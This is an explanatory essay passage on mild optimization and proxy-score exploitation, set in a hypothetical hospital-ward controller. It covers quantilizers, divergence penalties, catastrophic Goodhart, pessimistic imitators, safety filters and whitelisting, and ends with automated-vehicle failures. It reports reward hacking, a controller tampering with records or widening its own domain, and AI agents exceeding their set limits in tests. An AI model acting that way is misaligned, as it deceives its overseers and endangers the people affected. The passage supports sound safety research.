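Jessica Taylor proposed an optimizer of this kind, the quantilizer, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, illustrates the problem with an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a familiar distribution instead of taking the single best option. It is one way to build what Taylor and colleagues call a mild optimizer, a system that pursues its goal "without trying too hard". With q = 0.01, the ward's controller could work like this:

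1. Draw 10,000 schedules from the familiar distribution.
2. Predict the detector's reading for each one and rank them.
3. Pick one of the best 100 at random.

Let p(x) be the probability of choice x under the familiar distribution and π(x) its probability under the quantilizer. For choices in the top fraction, π(x) = p(x)/q. For choices below it, π(x) = 0, and a choice on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. So π(x) is never more than p(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm that x does, and harm is never negative, then

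E_π[c] = Σ π(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q)·E_p[c]

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the nurses chose. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however wrong the detector is and however well the controller predicts its readings. The quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any selection method under the same cap, because it gives the best-scoring choices as much probability as the cap allows.

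A common alternative, best-of-n selection, draws n options and takes the one with the highest score. An option x can be selected only if it is drawn, so the probability of selecting it is at most n·p(x). Taking the best of 100 schedules therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

### Average accuracy can be enough

Suppose the detector is badly wrong on 1 in 10,000 ordinary choices. With q = 0.01, the controller makes such a choice at most 1 time in 100. The true figure may well be close to that, since bad overestimates tend to land in the top 1%. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one is up to

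1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With q = 0.1, it falls to about 10%. Keeping it near 1% with q = 0.01 would require a detector that is badly wrong on at most one ordinary choice in a million.

These numbers are uncomfortable, but they depend only on average-case reliability. In the earlier example, one of the 10,000 permitted states scored 1.0 but was worth 0, and it ruined the result because the controller picked it every time. If all 10,000 are equally likely under the familiar distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks that state once in 100 times. The thin spikes that Cross and colleagues constructed do much less harm for the same reason. If a spike is so thin that random tests almost never hit it, a quantilizer will rarely hit it either.

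Small, common errors need to be bounded separately from large, rare ones. If the detector is off by 0.02 on average and q is 0.01, dividing by q gives a bound of 2, which is useless for values between 0 and 1. But if the error is at most 0.02 on all but 1 in 10,000 ordinary choices, and at most 1 on the rest, the bound is much tighter. The small errors add at most 0.02 to the quantilizer's expected error. The quantilizer picks one of the rare choices with probability at most 0.01, so the large errors add at most 0.01, for a total of at most 0.03.

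### What the nurses have to be like

The bound's usefulness depends on the familiar distribution. Someone has to run a great many tests to establish the rate of 1 in 10,000, and the nurses must already choose good schedules often enough for the top 1% to be worth using.

The detector must also catch the mistakes that nurses often make. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget some failures when writing a reward, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If nurses give too much sedative on one night in 50 and the detector scores the patients as contented, those nights can make up the whole top 1%. The controller may then oversedate patients every night without exceeding the cap.

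Repeated choices cause another problem. Suppose nurses give a patient a strong sleeping pill on one night in 100, which does no harm, but 30 nights in a row would leave him dependent on it. If the nights are independent, the probability of 30 pills in a row under the familiar distribution is 10⁻⁶⁰. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each night separately may give him the pill every night. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to settings where each action changes the state in which the next is chosen, and gives an efficient algorithm. However, it assumes that the harms from different choices are independent, while the harm from each pill depends on whether the patient also took one on the nights before.

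The designer could apply the cap to a month's plan as a whole, which would keep the probability of 30 pills in a row below 10⁻⁵⁷. But a plan of 100 choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad misreading, has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Multiplying that by 100 gives a bound of nearly 100%. A cap on long plans can therefore limit accumulated harm that a cap on single choices misses, but only if the detector is right about almost all of those plans.

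### Four measures of distance

A quantilizer limits the density ratio w(x) = π(x)/p(x) for every choice. Other methods limit an average of this ratio, or only require it to be finite. The table compares the methods at the same distance from the familiar distribution as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The last column gives the highest probability each limit allows for a set of choices whose total probability under the familiar distribution is 1 in 10,000.

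| Limit on | Formula | Value at q = 0.01 | Highest probability permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | max w(x) | 100 | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_π[w(x) − 1] | 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence | E_π[log w(x)] | 4.6 | 57% |
| Support | w(x) finite for every x | finite | 100% |

If b is the ordinary probability of the bad choices and s their probability under the controller, the chi-squared row follows from

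s ≤ b + √(χ²·b·(1 − b))

and the KL row from

s·log(s/b) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL

A KL constraint can allow large changes in probability because KL depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Making a choice 5,000 times as likely adds less than twice as much KL per use as making it 100 times as likely.

Many systems subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the score U instead of setting a fixed budget. The best policy is then proportional to p(x)·e^(U(x)/β). If the score always lies between 0 and 1, no density ratio under this policy exceeds e^(1/β), so β = 0.217 gives the same cap of 100 as the quantilizer. This cap depends on the score's upper limit. If the score is the sum of readings from 100 choices and can reach 100, the cap on the ratio for the whole sequence rises to e^(100/β), which gives no protection.

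The support condition comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour. Taken literally, it may exclude nothing, because a standard language model gives some positive probability to every possible text, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A stricter, behaviour-supported version forbids any choice whose ordinary probability is below a threshold ε. If the probabilities of all the bad choices total 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 5,000, no single one can reach the threshold, so the rule excludes them all, however hard the controller searches.

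Exact schedules almost never repeat, so nearly all good ones would fall below the threshold too. The designer would have to group schedules into types, such as "usual rounds with one extra visit". But a common type may contain a few schedules that the detector misreads, and the controller could choose those every night. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also note in *Correlated Proxies* that offline learning addresses a different problem, in which the record covers too few situations, whereas here the score itself is wrong. They leave open whether offline learning methods would help.

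### KL divergence and very large errors

Developers of language models already use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a model to maximize a score based on people's judgments, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this method can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

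Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. A policy that raises this to 5 in 1,000 increases the average score by more than 5, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.07 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the policy instead produces errors above a million 5 times in a million, the score increases by a similar amount and the divergence falls to about 0.00014 nats. The system behaves almost exactly as before, so its true value hardly changes while its score can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it is milder than the catastrophes Cross and colleagues describe, in which the true value fell to its minimum.

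A ward reading between 0 and 1 has no heavy tail. But a detector that adds up satisfied wants has no upper limit, and if it misread a ventilation system, it could report a billion satisfied agents there. Capping the score would prevent this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort a score whose real differences are huge, as when a stock trader's reward no longer reflects very large gains and losses.

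Quantilizers with a very small q have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that keeps only options whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options returns to its ordinary level if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. So beyond some point, a smaller q increases the risk and brings less benefit.

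If the error has light tails and is independent of true value, both methods can achieve arbitrarily high true value, provided that true value has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of true value, yet the options with the highest scores are worth no more than average. A detector that made its largest errors on patients in a middling state would behave like this.

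They also tested two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random strings and of texts by another language model looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case. A search for strings with very high scores found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring about those models, but the tests measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

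### Chi-squared divergence and the states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that designers choose a score because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. Let r be the correlation between score and true value under the familiar distribution, and measure every gain in standard deviations. Then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r)·(gain in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

The part of the score that doesn't track true value has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under ordinary behaviour. Moving to a distribution at divergence χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so this part can raise the average score by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any gain beyond that must come from higher true value. The policy also has to stay within the support of ordinary behaviour, since otherwise χ² is infinite.

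This gives some idea of how mild a quantilizer has to be. Suppose r = 0.8 and the scores are normally distributed:

| q | Gain in score | √((1 − r²)·χ²) | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.80 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.97 | none |

The real outcome at q = 0.01 may be excellent, but a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee it.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the designer should compare the states a policy visits, not just its choice of action in each state. In one of their simulations, the score rewards saving money on insulin for a patient with diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to ordinary treatment in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no limit on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement. The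 ward's dimmed lights, closed windows and postponed round are a similar case.

They compared penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward in each, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
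| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimization did far worse than ordinary behaviour in every environment. In the traffic simulation, for example, where the score was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. Penalties on actions brought essentially no improvement for the pandemic and glucose problems. Penalties on states and actions together improved on ordinary behaviour in all four environments where they differ from penalties on actions (the two are equivalent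 in RLHF for chatbots). Chi-squared penalties usually did slightly better than KL penalties, although the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

These results make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A hospital couldn't choose the strength this way without already knowing what its patients truly wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that chi-squared penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would matter less. But they estimated the divergence with a second network that learned to tell the policy's states from ordinary ones. This reintroduces a learned test of familiarity, which a strong controller might find ways around.

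### When an imitator stands in for the nurses

Nobody knows the true probability distribution of the nurses' choices, so the designer would train an imitator on records of those choices and limit how far the controller diverges from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that using an imitator in place of the true distribution can remove much of the protection.

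Suppose nurses never switch off a patient's monitor, but an imitator trained on too little data to rule this out gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still an excellent model, since the nurses' KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. A controller that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the nurses. If the score favours switching off monitors, optimizing it pushes the controller to increase that small probability.

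Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight, always leaves such openings in new situations:

1. Take any hypothesis about how nurses behave, and some event that has never happened on the ward, such as a power cut during a visit.
2. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with it until that event and afterwards does whatever maximizes the score.
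3. If the event and the score are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, by Δ bits. The imitator therefore gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original hypothesis.
4. No record can distinguish the two hypotheses before the event happens.
5. Once it does, the controller can follow the score-maximizing policy for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ bits of KL divergence.

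More records of ordinary nights don't solve this problem. As records accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and its KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with silence, which the sentiment model scored as a neutral 0.5. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator was large at the start,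 while it established this pattern, and very small afterwards. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student's "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained silence at least as often, so a small divergence per word doesn't rule out this behavior. The experiment shows that an agent can adopt a simple and unusual habit without diverging much from the untrained model, but it doesn't test the whole theorem, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing the score.

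Replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse. Even with a perfect model of the nurses, a controller limited to a distance of 5% can move 5% of its choices to whatever scores highest, including actions no nurse would ever take.

### Pessimism

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the nurses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

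p_pess(x) = min over plausible models i of p_i(x)

If the true model is in the set of plausible models, p_pess(x) is never higher than the nurses' real probability, so a controller within a given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is also within that limit of the nurses. An action the nurses would never take has probability zero, so a controller within any finite limit never takes it. A parameter α determines how much weight a model needs to count as plausible. If the true model's initial weight is w and α is below δ·w, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

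Where the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. The cube of that probability has a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But in the worst case the models agree on nothing, and the system can't act without help. No one can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small collection of trained networks as a substitute where catastrophes are possible.

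A designer can also apply pessimism to the score, with no familiar distribution involved. The controller rates each option by the worst plausible model of what the patients want:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care and an extra visit | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higher dose of sedative | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An optimizer that maximizes the average chooses the sedative, while the pessimist chooses the visit. If one of the models is correct, the true value of the pessimist's choice is at least the highest worst-case score, which here is 0.75. Unlike a quantilizer, the pessimist keeps this guarantee whether it makes one choice or a thousand, and searching harder can only raise the guaranteed value.

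Like KWIK learning, this approach assumes that at least one of the models is correct. If all three models classify a motionless patient as contented, relying on the most pessimistic one doesn't correct the error. Adding more models makes it likelier that one is correct, but also that some model rates every option as unacceptable. Quantilizers don't need a correct model, but they do need nurses who rarely do things the detector misreads. Which assumption is safer depends on whether the designer trusts the models or the nurses' habits more.

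### Errors near the starting point

Wahi built an exact model small enough to check by hand. In it, a system produces one of five outputs, and two scores, A and B, serve as proxies for true value.

| Output | Ordinary probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
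| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimization, the expected true value is 0.3085. Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while score B overrates the most common output, a.

Under score A, moderate optimization helps. A policy with a KL penalty reaches a true value of about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried. Best-of-n selection reaches 0.68, then approaches 0.10 as it concentrates on e. A third optimizer, which can only shift probability a limited amount along one fixed direction, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on e.

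Under score B, the same limited optimizer falls from 0.3085 to about 0.042, while its score rises to 0.87. It does this by raising the probability of output a from 0.50 to 0.92, a density ratio of only 1.84. The KL divergence is less than half a nat, a small fraction of the budgets in the silent-teacher experiment. No reasonable cap would have prevented this, because the error was already in the familiar distribution.

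Quantilizers do no better:

| q | True value under score A | True value under score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |

The zeros are consistent with the bound. If harm is 1 minus true value, ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.69, so a bound of twice that allows even the maximum harm of 1. On the ward, output a would be a common kind of bad night that the detector scores as good, such as a night when lonely patients lie quietly.

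Distance alone also can't rank policies by how much they exploit a score. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, of which the score overrates only the second. A policy at a KL divergence of 0.280 that moves towards the first output reduces the expected error from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy at a divergence of only 0.013 moves towards the second and increases the error to 0.40. When the error always lies within an interval of width M, there is still a general limit:

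|change in expected error| ≤ M·√(KL/2)

For M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.10. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 nats and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative.

### Whether the turning point can be found in advance

A designer who knew the true values would set q to 0.2 under score A and would not optimize at all under score B. A designer who saw only the scores could not tell this, because at q = 0.2 the expected score is 0.83 under A and 0.90 under B, even though the true result is worse under B.

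In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this is the general situation. They model optimization as keeping only the best-scoring fraction α of possible systems, as a quantilizer does with choices, and letting α shrink. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether this backfires depends on the tail of the gap between score and goal, and it seems to be safe only if that tail is thinner than the goal's. But nobody can write down people's true goal as a formula, so Maier and colleagues conclude that the tail of the gap can't be known either. The designer therefore can't tell in advance whether optimization will become harmful, or at what point. They add that for systems with very general goals, the harmful case is a plausible default, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score leaves out.

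A nurse can judge whether a patient had a good night without a formula, so testers can measure the gap on sampled nights even if nobody can write down the goal. The argument that the gap is inaccessible is much stronger for the far tail, which a random sample of nights will almost always miss. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is also a partial answer to this argument, because a designer who knows the correlation r can use it to confirm that some amount of optimization has improved true value, without knowing where improvement ends.

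Maier and colleagues call for a principled limit on optimization, for instance by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting what a model can represent. But if nobody knows where the turning point is, an early stop might already be too late, as it would be under score B. The hospital can instead set a quantilizer's limit from the base rate of bad misreadings, without knowing the turning point. If that rate is 1 in 10,000 and the hospital will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 per choice, it can set q at 0.1.

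## Keeping the physical world inside the domain

The ward can leave the validated domain even if every choice the controller makes is ordinary, because the ward's state also depends on other events, such as a window breaking on a cold night or a patient developing a fever. The controller therefore has to keep the ward in states from which it can prevent an exit from the domain, whatever happens next. Control engineers have studied this problem for decades.

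### Reachable and invariant sets

A state is reachable if some sequence of actions and disturbances leads to it from the present state. A set A of states is invariant if, for every state x in A, the controller has an action u such that

f(x, u, w) is in A for every disturbance w of the stated size

where f gives the next state. The same condition then holds at the next state, so the controller can stay in A forever.

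Not every state in the permitted region belongs to an invariant set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car on a race track. A fast car close to the edge is still on the track, but steering and braking may not be enough to keep it there, so the set of safe positions shrinks as the speed rises. Similarly, a patient who has just swallowed too many pills looks the same as he did on the nights when the detector was tested, but he will look different in an hour.

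Suppose testers have found the detector accurate when the ward is between 18 and 24 degrees. At each step the controller shifts the temperature by up to 2 degrees in either direction, and then the weather and open doors add some drift:

next temperature = temperature + shift + drift

If the drift is at most 1 degree, the whole range is invariant. The controller only has to bring the temperature to between 19 and 23 degrees before the drift, and it can do this from anywhere in the range. At 24 degrees, for example, it cools the ward by at least 1 degree.

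If the drift can be as large as 3 degrees, the controller has to bring the ward to exactly 21, because from any other temperature the drift could push it outside the range. The controller can do this from anywhere between 19 and 23. But the drift may then take the ward to 24, and from there another 3 degrees of upward drift would bring it to 25 even with full cooling. So no starting temperature is safe for more than one step. Choosing a smaller set of temperatures doesn't help, because from the warmest one the controller can cool the ward by only 2 degrees and the drift can then add 3, leaving it 1 degree above the set's maximum.

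A temperature range is invariant if and only if the largest shift is at least as big as the largest drift and the range is at least twice as wide as the largest drift. Narrow domains can fail the second condition. If testers had covered only 20.5 to 22 degrees, no heating system, however powerful, could guarantee that the temperature would stay in that range against a drift of 1 degree.

Without an invariant set, the ward may still stay inside the range for a long time. A controller that aims for 21 degrees can absorb one drift of 3 degrees, and the ward leaves the range only if a second large drift follows in the same direction. This will seldom happen if such drifts are rare and independent, but in a heatwave they may come one after another.

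### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the controller carries it out. Wang and colleagues define it as having a monitor that decides whether the action is safe, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. Suppose the ward is at 22 degrees and the controller requests 2 degrees of heating, because warm patients get higher readings. That could take the ward to 25 degrees, which is outside the safe set, so the filter intervenes. One type of filter switches to the fallback policy, which cools the ward towards 21. Another picks the safe action closest to the requested one, which is to heat by 1 degree. Switching interferes less often, but can make the system jerk back and forth if the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary.

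The second type often uses a control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(0) = 0 and α increases with h. For the ward's upper limit, h could be 24 minus the temperature, and α(h) could be 2h per hour. The temperature may then rise by up to 2 degrees per hour at 23 degrees, by 0.2 at 23.9, and not at all at 24. Robust versions require the condition to hold for every disturbance of a stated size.

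Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves a more demanding problem, which is to calculate for each state the largest margin that the controller can guarantee from then on:

V(x) = max over strategies of (min over time of the distance to the boundary)

The worst-case version assumes that the disturbance is always as harmful as possible. With a drift of at most 1 degree, V is 2 at 21 degrees, because the controller can keep aiming for 21 and the temperature will stay at least 2 degrees from either limit. With a drift of up to 3 degrees, V is negative everywhere. The states where V is at least zero form the largest possible safe set. But the standard method calculates V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of features. With 50 values per feature, five features require about 300 million points and ten require about 10¹⁷.

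A filter can work without mapping the whole safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which look for a backup plan that leads to a small invariant set. On the ward, that set might consist of quiet nights with all nurses on duty. The controller could move a bed only if the staff could return the ward to such a night from any state the move might leave it in. Shielding, a similar idea from reinforcement learning, replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions. Model-predictive shielding also checks safety by looking for a feasible plan at each step.

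Wang and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated car with five variables, for which they could calculate the true safe set. One barrier function had a false-safe rate (how often it classified unsafe states as safe) of 25.5%, and only 68% of its trials were collision-free. Another had a false-safe rate of 2.35%, but only 73% of its trials were collision-free. They suspect this share stayed low because they had smoothed the function to make the filter practical. A learned barrier function had no collisions and a false-safe rate of zero, but it classified 36.8% of safe states as unsafe.

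The true safe set was unavailable for a second car, which had seven variables, so Wang and colleagues simulated its motion for two seconds from each of a million starting states. They then chose a set in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states are unsafe. The controllers in these tests were designed to drive fast, not to find errors in the filter. A controller that searches for high detector readings might well reach those unsafe states. The engineers also had a simulator of the car's motion, but no such simulator exists for a patient.

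### People change on their own

Temperature is an easy case because the controller can reverse a change. Suppose instead that a patient learns that pressing the call button brings company. On every tested night a press meant pain or thirst, but now it often means that he is lonely. The controller can't make him forget this. Its largest possible shift is zero, while the drift is not, so it can't guarantee that what he knows stays within any limits. The same is true for a patient whose dementia progresses, or one whose daughter brings a device that speaks for him. Engineers can measure the weather for years to estimate the largest likely drift in temperature, but nobody knows how far a person's wants might move in one night.

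Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. A feverish patient looks unusual but still wants water, and a good detector may recognise this. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, as with the call button. Flehmig and colleagues consider this a greater threat because it invalidates the rules a system has learned.

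It would also be wrong for the controller to keep the patients from changing, even if it could. To do so, it might turn away visitors with new devices, or sedate anyone who was about to learn something. It is better to let people change and restrict the controller instead. If a patient starts using the call button differently, the controller stops optimizing the detector's reading of him until someone has retested the detector on him. The controller can obey that rule whatever the patients do, but someone or something still has to notice the change.

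### Permitting changes instead of states

A designer could also restrict what the controller changes. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a method called whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). The agent tracks how likely each object is to be a vase, a chair and so on. It receives a penalty whenever it changes these probabilities, unless the change is on a list of permitted ones, which it can learn from examples. If the agent knocks over a vase and its confidence that the object is a vase falls from 95% to 5%, the penalty is based on the change of 90 percentage points. Permission for a change doesn't cover its reverse, so an agent allowed to turn dirty plates into clean ones is still penalized for making clean plates dirty.

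TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where the reward depended only on reaching a goal quickly. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without side effects, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases. If the whitelist is incomplete, the agent misses opportunities but doesn't become dangerous, and it can ask a person to add a missing change if the omission blocks many good plans.

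On the ward, the list would have to include the change from "awake" to "asleep", and the controller could then cause that change with a sedative. The method depends on a vocabulary that distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. A commenter on the post thought whitelisting would help with housecleaning robots but probably not with superintelligence, and TurnTrout also doubted that it would keep working for much more capable systems.

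Whitelisting has a more specific problem, which TurnTrout calls clinginess. The agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to stop them. The easiest way to avoid penalties may be to put everything in "some kind of protected stasis". One remedy is to penalize only changes beyond those that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The patient could then learn about the call button without the controller incurring a penalty. But this requires predicting what he would have done otherwise, and TurnTrout doubts that such a comparison shows which effects the agent is responsible for.

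### Gaps in the guarantee

All of these methods assume that the controller receives the true state. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 degrees, the controller has to keep the reading between 19.5 and 22.5 to be sure the temperature stays between 19 and 23. The best general approach is to consider every state that fits the readings and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. Partial observation can be enough. When Wang and colleagues replaced the second car's direct measurement of its distance from the racing line with 20 laser readings, both of the learned filters they tested still prevented every collision, but those readings contained the information the car needed. A patient who lies still, however, may be asleep or in too much pain to move, and if a proposed action would be harmful in the second case, the controller has to determine which it is before acting. When the instruments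 can't measure wants themselves, a filter that is safe in every possible case may permit very few actions.

The ward may also stay inside the domain because the controller has moved problems elsewhere. For example, the controller could transfer restless patients to another ward or use up the hospital's supply of painkillers. TurnTrout describes a related failure, in which an agent sets something in motion, stops looking, and later treats the result as a new object unrelated to its actions. The hospital can monitor the ward's border by keeping the numbers of transfers, drug orders, messages and borrowed staff within their usual ranges, and by continuing to count transferred patients in the score. This works fairly well for things that someone can count as they cross the border, but it misses effects such as the exhaustion of a nurse who has gone home.

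Third, the controller can affect the evidence that defines the domain. TurnTrout points out that whitelisting wouldn't penalize an agent for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because it would still be a hard drive afterwards. If the drive held the records of tested nights and the magnet erased them, nobody could tell where the domain ends. The controller can also widen the domain without sabotage. Suppose the hospital adds every night without complaints to the tested set and permits anything within half a degree of a tested night. The controller can then raise the upper limit from 24 to 30 degrees in 12 nights, even if nobody has checked a reading.

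The hospital should therefore keep the records and the membership test on a computer that the controller can't write to, and extend the domain only after a person has checked the detector under the new conditions. TurnTrout adds that an agent that proposes additions to its whitelist should be indifferent to whether people approve them, so that it has no reason to manipulate anyone. Instruments are harder to protect, because a controller that runs the lights and moves the beds can always influence what a camera records. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had exceeded the limits set for them during tests. This is only partial evidence about wards, because a ward can leave its domain without any request that a computer could block.

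Finally, small permitted steps can add up. If a whitelist permits a change from A to B and another from B to C, it also permits the change from A to C. TurnTrout's agent can even make changes that aren't on the list if they happen slowly enough, because it treats them as sensor noise. A controller that shortens visits by five minutes a week has cut them by an hour after 12 weeks, and a test that compares each week with the one before won't flag the change. Comparing every night with a fixed set of tested nights solves this. For harm that builds up in the body, the state also has to include some history, such as the total dose of sleeping pills over the past 30 days. This works only for histories that someone thought to record, and it gives the filter more features to handle.

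### The limits of automated vehicles

Engineers try to keep automated vehicles within tested conditions when the vehicles operate in public. Each vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle that reaches the border of this domain should either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping.

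Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, seven American companies answered questions about the remote staff who advise their vehicles, but all of them refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. There are some indirect clues:

- Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if they were busy every minute, that would be less than two minutes of help per ride.
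- A copy of Zoox's regulatory filings on the website Platform Aeronaut lists 935 driverless stoppage incidents and 50,433 driverless trips for the second quarter of 2026, or about one incident per 54 trips. This is an unofficial copy, and a stoppage needn't mean that the vehicle had left its domain.
- In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), lane lines were hard to see in 58 of 749 takeovers by human drivers (7.7%), and another vehicle cut in suddenly in 82. The researchers chose these cases because they were extreme, so the percentages don't show how often drivers have to take over.

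Vehicles can also leave their domain without detecting that they have left it. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. It issued a software update but later had to pause its service in Atlanta after another taxi drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). In November its taxis blocked flooded intersections in San Francisco.

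Something similar happened with construction zones. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported in May that Waymo was pausing highway service while it improved how its taxis handled these zones. In November, three of the taxis drove into another construction zone. California then banned them from its freeways because of "recurring incursions", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

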